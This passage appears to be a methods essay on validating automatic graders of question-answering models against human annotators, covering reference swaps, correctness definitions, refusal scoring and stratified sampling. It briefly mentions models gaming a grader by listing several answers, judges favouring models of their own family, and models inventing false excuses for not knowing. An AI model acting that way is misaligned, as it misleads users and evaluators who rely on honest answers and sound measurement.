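The GPT-3.5 grader was the best automatic evaluator of FiD's short answers but much worse than string matching on Bing Chat's. Wang and colleagues say the likely cause is the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's answers, even though they had already removed the citations and closing questions. The second annotator's agreement varied by only 1.3 points across the five systems.

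Most of the grader's trouble was with sensitivity. It accepted 94.2% of FiD's correct answers but only 64.8% of Bing Chat's. The published precision figures imply that it also accepted about 7.6% of FiD's wrong answers and 11.6% of Bing Chat's. Putting these rates into the formula, with the annotators' verdicts as the true accuracy, gives:

FiD: 0.689 × 0.942 + 0.311 × 0.076 = 0.673

Bing Chat: 0.799 × 0.648 + 0.201 × 0.116 = 0.541

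The grader's actual scores put FiD first of the five systems and Bing Chat last, while the annotators put Bing Chat first and FiD fourth. The grader disagreed with the annotators on six of the ten pairs of systems, while string matching disagreed with them on only one.

The wording of the prompt changed how much the grader's accuracy varied across systems. Telling it to ignore background information lowered its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers further, to 65.7%. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 80.4% and lowered its accuracy on FiD's to 90.2%, which cut the spread across systems from 24 points to 10. The step-by-step prompt is therefore much better for comparing systems, but someone who looked only at FiD's answers would have rejected it.

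Kamalloo and colleagues found that automatic graders also accepted answers that people rejected. Their annotators rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers, and 47 of those 86 contained claims that the team could not attribute to any source, typically in a long, plausible statement. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and the GPT-4 grader accepted 9. Their specificity on this system's answers was therefore at most 65%, 79% and 90%, respectively.

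These false acceptances were numerous enough to account for the reversal between the two versions of InstructGPT. The InstructGPT grader accepted about 232 zero-shot answers and 204 few-shot answers. Subtracting the 30 unsupported answers from the zero-shot total leaves about 202, which puts the few-shot version narrowly ahead, as the annotators did. The same subtraction for BEM leaves 173 zero-shot answers against 179 few-shot answers. This suggests but does not prove that false acceptances caused the reversal, because Kamalloo and colleagues did not publish a matching count for the few-shot version, which may also have benefited from them.

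### Graders that overrule the reference

In one example from Wang and colleagues' data, the GPT-3.5 grader accepted a wrong answer even though it had been given the correct one. The question asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal. The reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but the model being graded answered Bidhan Chandra Roy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grader may have used its own knowledge instead of the reference.

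Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this behaviour in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the reference answers to questions from four benchmarks with false ones. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same benchmark. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. They also prepared two sentences for each question, one giving the original answer and one the false answer. A grader that follows the reference should accept whichever sentence agrees with it and reject the other.

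Before the swap, most of the thirteen graders tested were right well over 90% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of them lost under random swaps on an open version of Natural Questions and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Grader | Loss on Natural Questions | Loss on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
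| Qwen 3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 |

When SciQ's reference answers were replaced with false ones, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, the score a grader would get by rejecting every answer. It accepted only 14% of the answers that agreed with the false reference. Other graders failed differently. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, more often erred by accepting the original answer, which is true but contradicts the new reference.

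The cause seems to be a conflict between the reference answer and the grader's own answer. When Lee and colleagues used a grader's own wrong answer as the reference, the loss almost disappeared. Losses were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model is probably less confident.

Lee and colleagues' figures support the claim that more parameters don't help a model that answers without reasoning first. Qwen 3 30B did slightly worse than Qwen 3 4B, and Qwen 2.5 32B did worse than Qwen 2.5 7B on Natural Questions. These results are too narrow to support their broader conclusion that greater capacity does not cure the problem.

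But among the reasoning versions of Qwen 3, the larger model lost far less than the smaller one. GPT-5, the most capable grader in the study, lost at most 2.8 points on any benchmark with either kind of swap, so the paper's statement that all the graders showed substantial drops is wrong for GPT-5. Stronger models have followed GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so this weakness is better described as one of older graders and those that don't reason.

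Asking an older model to reason can make its judgements worse. A step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4o's loss on SciQ under random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while an instruction to judge only by the reference lowered it to 34.1.

The test is also harsher than ordinary grading. One swapped reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The grader rejected the answer "Bing Russell" because the enemy is Shere Khan, and the study counted that as an error, even though the verdict is right if the goal is to judge whether answers are true. When a reference is wrong and the grader correctly overrules it, its verdict is closer to a human accuracy judgement.

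The grader's knowledge may distort a ranking by favouring some models over others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a judge model's own answers served as the standard. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong. The judge's error rates therefore depended on which model it was judging, and unequal error rates make a reversal possible.

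### How well recent graders agree with people

Agreement is much better when a recent model grades answers against a good reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, first tested graders on mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can establish whether an answer is right. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. A Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with a reference, so the reference mattered far more than model size.

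Chandak and colleagues then had people grade four leading models' answers to 619 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult tests of academic knowledge. The better automatic graders agreed with a human about as closely as two humans agreed with each other. The rankings hardly changed when the team switched between three different automatic graders, and the team found no sign that graders favoured their own answers. They stress that graders this reliable are recent, and that those from two years earlier would have looked much less convincing.

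The questions suited automatic grading, though, because Chandak and colleagues kept only those that both annotators considered specific and that had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the original questions. It also removes most of the cases that the graders got wrong in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, where questions with several answers and faulty questions or references accounted for about a third of the 493 rejected answers. The human graders also compared answers with the reference, so the agreement shows that models can match answers as people do, but not that the accepted answers are true. The team also didn't test models that game the grader, for example by giving several answers at once.

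*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models as graders with three annotators on 1,994 answers. Only half of the models agreed with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Newer models did not always agree more closely with the annotators. The chat version of GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' average marks, while the much older Llama 3 70B had 0.88.

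Han and colleagues warn that correlation can hide a constant bias, since a grader that always marks too low can still correlate almost perfectly with human scores. Such a grader can still rank models correctly if it marks them all down by the same amount, but agreement figures that pool every model's answers can't show whether it does.

A check that reports each answering model separately is therefore more useful for comparing them. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) includes one. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers and GPT-4o's, and two annotators labelled 400 of them, 200 from each model. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.97 between Gemini and one annotator, 0.93 between Gemini and the other, and 0.95 between the two annotators. Agreement was similar for both answering models, so there was little sign that Gemini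 favoured its own answers.

An automatic grader can also have a clear bias even when its overall agreement with human raters is high. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers.

| | Raters: correct | Raters: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Measured against the human raters, the grader had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. It scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, almost ten points below the raters' 72.0%, partly because it rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference. A model that habitually gives more detail might therefore lose fewer points than GPT-4o, and the grader could overstate that model's lead over GPT-4o. The raters marked only GPT-4o's answers, so we can't tell from this study whether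 that happens.

Graders can also accept a wrong answer by reading it too literally. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five answers to one question in which the model reported finding nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The grader accepted all five, as a containment check would, but the human graders disagreed.

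Comparing two graders with each other is a weaker test than comparing either with people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. This is good evidence that the choice between them hardly affected the results. But if both graders reject correct answers that the references leave out, they will agree on those too.

### Copied wording and paraphrase

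The wording of an answer can affect the verdict even when a language model does the judging. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five automatic evaluators, including GPT-4-turbo, on the related task of deciding whether a source document supports a claim. The study grouped the claims by the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document.

The evaluators were more likely to reject a supported claim when it shared few word sequences with the document, and more likely to accept an unsupported claim when it shared many. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's wording.

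In a ranking, both errors favour a model that copies over one that paraphrases, because the paraphrasing model loses credit for true claims and the copying model gains credit for false ones. Overlap scores favour copying too.

Evaluators with the same balanced accuracy can still differ in this way. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. A smaller specialised model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had the same balanced accuracy with nearly the reverse rates. If each evaluator's rates held for every system, Collot and colleagues' argument implies that the two would rank systems equally well, but they would give very different figures for how often each system was wrong.

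However, the rates varied. On news summaries, GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the room for improvement was off by 7.3 points for small systems and 0.8 points for large ones.

Godbole and Jia report that GPT-4-turbo misordered 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misordered 20%. A pair counts as misordered if the evaluator finds a statistically significant difference where the human labels show none, or misses one that they do show. But no evaluator reversed a ranking by finding one system significantly better when the human labels showed the other to be significantly better.

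That is only partly reassuring, because each dataset had at most six systems, and most pairs of systems were too close for the human labels to separate. The evaluators also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on wording. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a current grader by comparing its sensitivity on answers that reuse the reference's words and answers that don't.

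## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

An automatic score can rank two models differently than annotators do because it is based on a different definition of a correct answer from the one the annotators use. Collecting more labels won't settle this kind of disagreement; evaluators first need to write down what "correct" means.

### Agreement with the reference or with the world

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the reference, even if the reference was false. One of their questions was whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first. The reference is "film", which the team lists as a factual error (the novel came out in 1976 and the film in 1977). "A book" would still be wrong under their rule. The team dropped questions with unusable references, such as a single bracket, but kept those with false ones.

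Kamalloo and colleagues let their annotators look up the facts instead, so a true answer could get credit even when it contradicted the reference.

The two standards are reference-relative correctness, or agreement with the stored answer, and world-relative correctness, or agreement with the facts. They can disagree even when the reference is sound. When asked where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, ChatGPT-3.5 said the East Side of town, which is true. Wang's annotators marked this wrong because the reference was "Tulsa, Oklahoma". An annotator with only the question and a search engine could easily have accepted it.

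Reference-relative judgements are quicker to make because the annotator only has to compare two short texts. They are also the right standard for testing whether a grader matches answers to references as people do. Some recent work still uses them. The annotation guide in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), for example, requires a correct answer to contain at least one reference answer. But reference-relative judgements can't show which of two models is more accurate if the references are wrong or incomplete. They may also favour systems such as FiD that were trained on the benchmark's questions, because these systems can learn the habits of the people who wrote the references. World-relative judgements are therefore the right standard for settling a dispute about accuracy.

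### What F1 measures besides accuracy

Token F1 reflects brevity, format and completeness as well as accuracy. Annotators who judge only accuracy deliberately ignore brevity and format, and they usually give no partial credit.

Some users need those other qualities. A program that copies answers into a date field needs only "1960", and a voice assistant needs replies that are easy to listen to. Someone compiling a list of drug interactions may prefer an answer that gives four out of five to one that gives none, although an annotator might mark both wrong. For these users, the model with the higher F1 could be the better choice even if annotators find it less accurate. But a penalty for writing a full sentence is irrelevant to someone reading replies in a chat window.

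Token F1 mixes brevity with correctness, so even a user who needs short answers should not rely on it to find them. Reporting accuracy, length and format separately is better. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing a model's ability to follow a format on its own and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure isn't mistaken for a failure at the task.

This applies construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Three of its narrower checks are relevant here. Content validity is whether a test covers every important part of what it is supposed to measure, so a reference list that omits good answers lacks it. Convergent validity is whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as human accuracy judgements. Discriminant validity is whether a score stays independent of things it isn't supposed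 to measure. Token F1 fails this last check as a measure of accuracy when the models being compared write answers of very different lengths.

Benchmark papers often don't settle these questions. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because the first and second reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers they both coded (an average kappa of 0.52).

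Ilia and Aziz found similar gaps in 67 papers on estimating a model's confidence in its own answers. Sixty-one of the papers used an automatic method to judge correctness, and only 14 of those checked the method against human judgements. In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not tell how the researchers had judged correctness.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to measure construct validity statistically. One existing approach, the latent factor model, treats benchmark scores as noisy measurements of a few hidden capabilities. It leaves out model size, so the main "capability" it finds is often just a proxy for size. Another approach, based on scaling laws, predicts scores from size or from a summary of other scores, but it does not account for measurement error and overfits the observed benchmarks.

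Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls a structured capabilities model. A language model's size helps predict its capabilities, which in turn predict its scores with some error. After accounting for complexity, this approach fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, better than latent factor models did. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law models did.

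The method can help test whether a collection of benchmarks measures a common ability, but it can't determine whether to trust one score or a group of annotators when they disagree. If every benchmark in the collection used exact match, a model that wrote long answers would lose points on all of them, and someone using the method could easily mistake this for low ability.

### Rulings on hedges, guesses and lists

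Even annotators who agree to judge by the facts need rules for answers that are partly right or not quite answers. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) give many of these rules in the instructions for the model grader of *KoSimpleQA*, a benchmark of 938 short questions about Korean culture. They adapted the instructions from SimpleQA, an earlier benchmark in English. The examples below are possible answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha.

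| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but the model says it isn't sure | Correct |
| Malia | Wrong |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Wrong |
| Malia, but the model says it isn't sure of the other | Not attempted |
| Three possible pairs of names, with no choice between them | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted |
| The model doesn't know, and says such records are usually hidden | Wrong |

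Under these rules, hedging does not change whether an answer is marked correct. This helps cautious chat models, which would lose credit if answers had to be confident. The rule on several candidates puts models that list possibilities at a disadvantage, because they get credit only if they settle on the right one. Under containment, the three pairs of names would count as correct because one of them is.

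Guides differ most on how to judge answers that are lists. Ko and colleagues avoided some problems by wording questions carefully. For example, their question about the white background of South Korea's flag asks for all three of its symbolic meanings. Wang's guide rejects an answer that gives fewer items than the question requests. Kamalloo and colleagues were more lenient with open lists. For a question about strict nature reserves in the Philippines, they accepted an answer that matched just one of the six references, which were an incomplete list.

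Counting incomplete lists as correct favours models that stop early, and can considerably change the size of a lead. Wang and colleagues classified 7.6% of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions as incomplete, compared with 2.8% of GPT-4's. Counting incomplete answers as correct would widen Bing Chat's lead from about one point to about six. This estimate is rough because the published error shares don't add up exactly to the share of answers the annotators rejected.

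Graders also need a rule for misspelt answers. Wang's guide counts them as wrong, while the instructions for *KoSimpleQA* accept "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". The strict rule probably lowers the scores of models that are weak in the language of the answer, even when spelling is their only error.

### False additions and the wrong level of detail

A model may answer correctly and then add something false. Ilia and Aziz tell annotators not to check extra claims unless they are so nonsensical that they spoil the whole answer. Wang's guide also considers only the direct answer. These rules favour models that write a lot, because these models can add false details without losing credit.

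Kamalloo and colleagues appear stricter, since 47 of the zero-shot InstructGPT answers that their annotators rejected contained untraceable claims. But they don't report how many of the 47 began with a correct direct answer. In the example they print, the main answer is false. The model named Jack Nicholson as the winner of the best actor Oscar in 1975, but he won in 1976. Annotators following Ilia and Aziz's guide would reject that answer too.

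The ruling could still have affected which version of InstructGPT came first. Kamalloo's annotators accepted 215 of the zero-shot version's answers and 228 of the few-shot version's. If 14 of the 47 had a correct direct answer, a guide that ignored anything added to the direct answer would put the zero-shot version ahead, assuming the few-shot version gained nothing from the same rule. A team can avoid this choice by asking annotators for two verdicts on each answer, one on the direct answer and one on whether the rest contains a false claim.

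Vague answers need a different rule. Wang's guide accepts "Canada" for where *Oak Island* was filmed, and Kamalloo and colleagues treated "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent. This favours models that give vague answers when unsure, because the century is much easier to get right than the year. For numbers, Ko and colleagues store an acceptable range with the reference answer. If a paper has about 120,000 citations and the range is 118,000 to 122,000, then "119k" is correct, "113k" is wrong, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

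The opposite problem is unrequested detail. The United States added the 50th star to its flag on 4 July 1960. If a question asks only for the year, an answer of 5 July 1960 has the right year but the wrong day. Wang's guide requires every part of a date to be right when the question needs a full date, but it doesn't cover full dates given when only the year was needed. The simplest solution is to treat the wrong day as a false addition. Ko and colleagues prevented some of these cases by rewriting questions to ask explicitly for a year or a full date.

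### Refusals

Wang and colleagues recorded refusals as answers, while Ilia and Aziz mark them wrong. SimpleQA and *KoSimpleQA* count them separately, so readers can calculate accuracy on attempted questions as well as overall. The two figures can rank models in opposite orders, as they do for these two models Ko and colleagues tested on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
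|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.5% | 0.3% | 90.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 89.0% | 9.4% | 15.1% |

Gemma answered more than five times as many questions correctly, but Llama was right more often when it gave an answer. Counting refusals as wrong favours models that always guess, while scoring only attempted questions favours models that refuse often, since they probably attempt the questions they are most likely to get right. Llama's lead on attempted questions therefore doesn't mean that it has more knowledge. A user who can look up the answer elsewhere may still prefer Llama, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

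The same distinction helps explain an apparent improvement. On an English translation of *KoSimpleQA*, turning on reasoning in HCX SEED 14B, a Korean model, raised its share of correct answers from 8.5% to 15.3%. Its accuracy among attempted questions stayed at 15.4%, but its refusals fell from 44.9% to 0.6%, so it got more answers right by attempting more questions.

These figures depend on what counts as a refusal. Ko and colleagues found that the earlier grading instructions too often treated bad answers as not attempted. They added rules to mark three kinds of answer wrong instead:

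- False refusals, in which the model invents a reason for not knowing. Asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, one model falsely claimed that there were no clear records.
- Irrelevant answers, such as a painter's name when the question asked for a different painter's courtesy name.
- Garbled text.

Changing only the wording of the instructions raised the grader's agreement with human experts on "not attempted" versus "wrong" from 75.27% to 97.58%. But the check used only one model's answers, and Ko and colleagues don't describe a separate set of answers for the final test. If the experts were applying the stricter definition, the gain shows that the new instructions convey that definition well, but not that the definition is right.

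The change also does not affect the overall share of correct answers, since it only moves answers between two categories that get no credit. It would affect a ranking by accuracy among attempted questions, because every false refusal now counts as a failed attempt.

The new instructions also contain a contradiction. Under the new rule, an answer counts as not attempted only if it offers no guess or partial explanation. But the instructions still include examples labelled as not attempted in which a model names only Malia or suggests three pairs of names. Graders could reasonably follow either the rule or the examples, so a team should check a new rule against every example it keeps.

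### Questions with more than one reasonable verdict

Some questions have answers that change. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "May 07, 2018" and "February 26, 2018" as the date of the next episode of *iZombie*, because either could be right depending on when someone asked. Judging by today's facts favours models that can search or have recent training data, while older models benefit if the facts are taken from when the benchmark was written. Ko and colleagues fixed the date at 31 December 2023. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change, along with those that had unusable references. They dropped 590 of the 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, so their ranking doesn't measure how the models handle that sixth of the benchmark.

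Adding a date doesn't resolve the ambiguity in other questions. Kamalloo's two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), mainly on ambiguous, list and time-dependent questions, such as "Who dies in *The Lost City of Z*?" On CuratedTREC, whose compilers had removed ambiguous and outdated questions, the annotators disagreed on only 8.0%. Ilia and Aziz also found less agreement on deliberately ambiguous questions (kappa 0.75) than on TriviaQA (0.88).

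Asking more people and taking a majority vote may not help when people find two verdicts reasonable, because the vote can depend on how they choose between them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choice, where the annotator picks one option, with response sets, where the annotator picks every reasonable option.

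If the options are "correct" and "wrong", there are three possible response sets: correct only, wrong only, and both. Forced choice cannot record the third. Guerdan and colleagues describe a forced-choice result as the product of how people really interpret the item, slips of attention, and how people choose when more than one option seems reasonable to them.

To see why the last of these matters, suppose 20% of annotators think an answer can only be correct, 20% think it can only be wrong, and 60% find both verdicts reasonable. If nine in ten of that last group choose "correct", the answer gets 20 + 54 = 74% of the votes. If only one in ten do, it gets 20 + 6 = 26%. The majority verdict reverses even though nobody has changed their mind about the answer.

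Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect by having five commercial language models judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge ranked best by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. The effect on accuracy judgements is probably smaller, because most factual questions are less open to interpretation than toxicity. But some factual questions also have more than one defensible answer. For example, the *Star Wars* novel came out before the film but was based on its screenplay, so "book" and "film" are both defensible answers to the question of which came first.

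Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both verdicts reasonable. The team can then calculate the ranking twice, once counting these answers as correct and once as wrong. Suppose, in another invented case, that annotators give two models' answers to 500 questions these verdicts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 350 | 340 |
| Either verdict reasonable | 20 | 45 |
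| Wrong | 130 | 115 |
| Accuracy if "either" counts as wrong | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy if "either" counts as correct | 74% | 77% |

The ranking depends entirely on the unclear answers, so the team should report that it can't tell from the labels which model is better. If A led under both counts, the ambiguity would not affect the ranking. The third option is only for answers that remain unclear after the annotator applies the guide, and it won't reveal mistakes in applying a clear rule.

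### A definition to adopt in advance

Most of these rulings favour one kind of model, so a team that makes them after seeing the ranking can end up choosing the winner without meaning to. A team that wants to compare models on accuracy could adopt the following definition beforehand, filling in the date:

> An answer is correct if its direct reply to the question is true as of [date], whether or not it matches the reference answer. Style, length and any misspelling that leaves the meaning clear don't affect the verdict. The reply must be as specific as the question requires. If the question asks for several items, the reply must give all of them and no false ones. If it asks for an example, one is enough. Graders judge a hedged reply as if it were confident. A reply that offers several candidates is correct only if it settles on one and that one is right. Graders judge the direct reply first,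 then record separately whether the rest of the answer contains a false claim, including any wrong detail that the question didn't ask for. They mark a plain refusal "not attempted". It earns no credit in overall accuracy, but the results include the number of refusals for each model. An invented excuse, an irrelevant reply or garbled text is wrong. If the question has several reasonable readings, a reply that is true under any of them is correct. If both verdicts still seem reasonable, graders mark the answer "either", and the results include the ranking with those answers counted first as correct and then as wrong.

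## Choosing the answers to check and having them annotated

Once a team has written down what counts as correct, it must choose which answers people will check and what those people may see. Poor choices can cause the wrong model to rank first, even if the annotators work carefully.

### Drawing the questions

The team should draw questions at random and have people judge every model's answer to each one. If it drew answers separately for each model, one model could get easier questions and rank higher for that reason alone. Kamalloo and colleagues judged all twelve systems on the same 301 questions. A later section explains how many questions a comparison needs. The team should also save the exact text of each answer, because a chat model may reply differently next time, and the human judgement and automatic score must apply to the same text.

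Uncertainty calculations should also treat each question, rather than each answer, as the unit, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared cheap and expensive language models as graders of olympiad proofs. Its main comparison used 200 proofs from only 30 problems. Resampling whole problems instead of single proofs widened the margins of error. Two of the three cheap graders, and a majority vote of all three, still looked no worse than Claude Opus 4.7. But the data no longer supported the stronger claim that DeepSeek-V4-Flash (one of those two graders) and the majority vote were each equivalent to Opus.

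### Random, disputed and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every question has the same chance of selection, so the share of a model's answers that annotators accept is a direct estimate of the model's accuracy. The same labels can be used to estimate the score's sensitivity and specificity. However, the sample may contain few examples of the score's less common verdict. If a score accepts 95% of answers, a random sample of 200 includes only about ten rejections, too few to show how often the score rejects correct answers.

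A sample of disputed items contains only answers on which two verdicts differ, such as the score's and an earlier annotator's. It can show which side is right more often in those disputes and why they arise, but you can't use it to estimate accuracy, sensitivity or specificity, because it leaves out every answer on which both verdicts are wrong.

Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, report a check of this kind on their program, which grades answers against references using fixed rules where it can and a language model elsewhere. They examined 80 answers on which the program disagreed with a benchmark's label. They attributed 53 of the disagreements to faulty labels or ambiguity and 27 to errors by the program.

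Benchmark mistakes may not account for two-thirds of the program's apparent errors overall. The 80 cases include 20 from each of four benchmarks, but the published accuracies imply about 65 disagreements on one and 252 on another. The reviewers were also the program's developers, and they could see both the label and the program's verdict. They sensibly left the benchmark scores unchanged.

In stratified sampling, the team divides the answers into groups and takes a set number from each. If the groups are the answers that passed automatic scoring and those that failed, the sample can estimate everything that a simple random sample can, usually more precisely. This requires weighting each group by its share of all the answers.

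### Checking only the rejections

A team that checks only the answers the score rejected is assuming that every answer matching the reference is correct. In an invented example, a score accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 answers. The team checks 100 of the 400 rejected answers and finds that 45 are correct. That suggests 180 of the rejected answers are correct, and counting all 600 accepted answers as correct too gives an accuracy of 78%.

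The team then checks 100 of the acceptances and finds that 10 are wrong. This suggests that only about 540 of the 600 acceptances are correct, so the estimate falls to (540 + 180) ÷ 1,000, or 72%. The first estimate was too high because checking rejections can only add correct answers to the total.

The error can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the score accepts 500 of a second model's answers, and that half of the answers it rejects are correct and 2% of those it accepts are wrong. Checking only the rejected answers gives the second model an estimated accuracy of 75%, three points below the first model, whereas checking both groups gives it 74%, two points above the first.

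The general formula for the two-group estimate is:

accuracy = a × p + r × q

Here a and r are the shares of all answers that the score accepted and rejected, p is the share of checked acceptances that are correct, and q is the share of checked rejections that are correct. For the first model, the estimated accuracy is ap + rq = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72.

The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically vary with the choice of answers to check. If the team checks n acceptances and m rejections, it is:

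standard error = √(a² × p(1 − p) ÷ n + r² × q(1 − q) ÷ m)

= √(0.36 × 0.09 ÷ 100 + 0.16 × 0.2475 ÷ 100) = 0.027

For 200 answers drawn at random, the standard error would be √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200) = 0.032. A simple random sample would need about 280 answers to be as precise as the stratified sample.

The weights are needed to estimate accuracy and sensitivity correctly. Annotators accepted 135 of the 200 checked answers, so a team that simply averaged the labels would report an accuracy of 67.5% instead of 72%. It would also calculate the score's sensitivity as 90 ÷ 135 = 67% instead of 0.54 ÷ 0.72 = 75%.

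With two models, the team can group the questions by whether the automatic score accepted both answers, only model A's, only model B's, or neither. It then draws questions from each group, has people judge both answers, and weights each group's results by its share of the benchmark. The number of groups doubles with each extra model, so a simple random sample is more practical for comparing many models.

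In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a sample stratified by verdict to test a program that decided whether an AI agent had carried out a harmful request. For each of five models, they drew six trials the program had scored as harmful and six it had scored as not harmful. Annotators who could not see the model, the test condition or the program's verdict confirmed 29 of the 30 harmful verdicts and 27 of the 30 not-harmful verdicts.

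The three missed cases matter most for a model that the program rarely scores as harmful. In one condition, the program scored 29% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's trials as harmful. Applying the pooled error rates gives a corrected rate of 0.29 × 29/30 + 0.71 × 3/30, or about 35%. This correction is rough, because six trials per verdict are too few to show whether the program's error rates for Gemini matched those for the other models.

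### What the annotators see

Annotators should not know which model wrote an answer, because they may expect more of a famous one. They should not see the automatic score, which could influence their judgement. If they are judging whether an answer is true, rather than whether it matches a reference answer, they should not see the reference either, because they may accept it as fact without checking.

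Even when the models' names are hidden, annotators may soon learn that long answers with source notes come from a particular chat model. Removing source notes and closing questions, as Wang and colleagues did with Bing Chat's answers, makes a model harder to recognise. These edits must not change the answer's factual claims.

Kamalloo's team hid the names and the status of reference answers, and the rest of its protocol is also a good model. Twelve systems answering 301 questions produce 3,612 answers, but many are identical. The team pooled identical answers to each question, which left 1,490 distinct question-and-answer pairs to judge, 59% fewer, and ensured that two systems got the same verdict for the same answer. Two annotators each judged every pair, using a search engine to look for evidence, and a third settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed.

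Search matters because a fluent false answer can easily sound right. It helps if annotators record the page that supports each verdict. Many search engines now show an AI-written summary above the results. This summary may repeat the mistake the annotator is supposed to catch, so it should not count as evidence on its own.

The protocol has two weaknesses. First, the annotators were the paper's own authors, who may have recognised the long answers as InstructGPT's. Second, the team added the answers that annotators accepted to the references and rescored every system, but it doesn't describe removing references that the annotators rejected. If none were removed, a false answer that matched a false reference still counted as correct, and the human check could only raise a system's score.

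That would favour the systems with the most exact matches. EMDR² had about 160 and zero-shot InstructGPT about 38. If 5% of these matches were false, EMDR² would lose eight answers counted as correct and InstructGPT two, which would move InstructGPT from five answers behind EMDR² to one ahead. So this possible flaw would make the disagreement between exact match and people look smaller than it is. A team can avoid it by calculating accuracy from the annotators' verdicts, including those on answers that match a reference.

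The same pair of annotators should judge all the models' answers to a question, in random order. They then need to research the question only once, and if one annotator is unusually strict, this affects every model's scores equally.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

The percentage of answers on which two annotators agree can be misleading. In Grayzel's sample of 200 proofs, a grader that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

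kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions of "correct" and "wrong". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that marks every answer wrong has a kappa of 0.

The formula works for any two sets of verdicts. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long tasks, had at least two people label each of 300 answers and compared the final labels with the verdicts of a model grader, Qwen3-32B. The paper doesn't apply the formula to the annotators or the grader, but its published counts are enough to calculate it.

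| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| Grader rejects | 15 | 88 | 103 |
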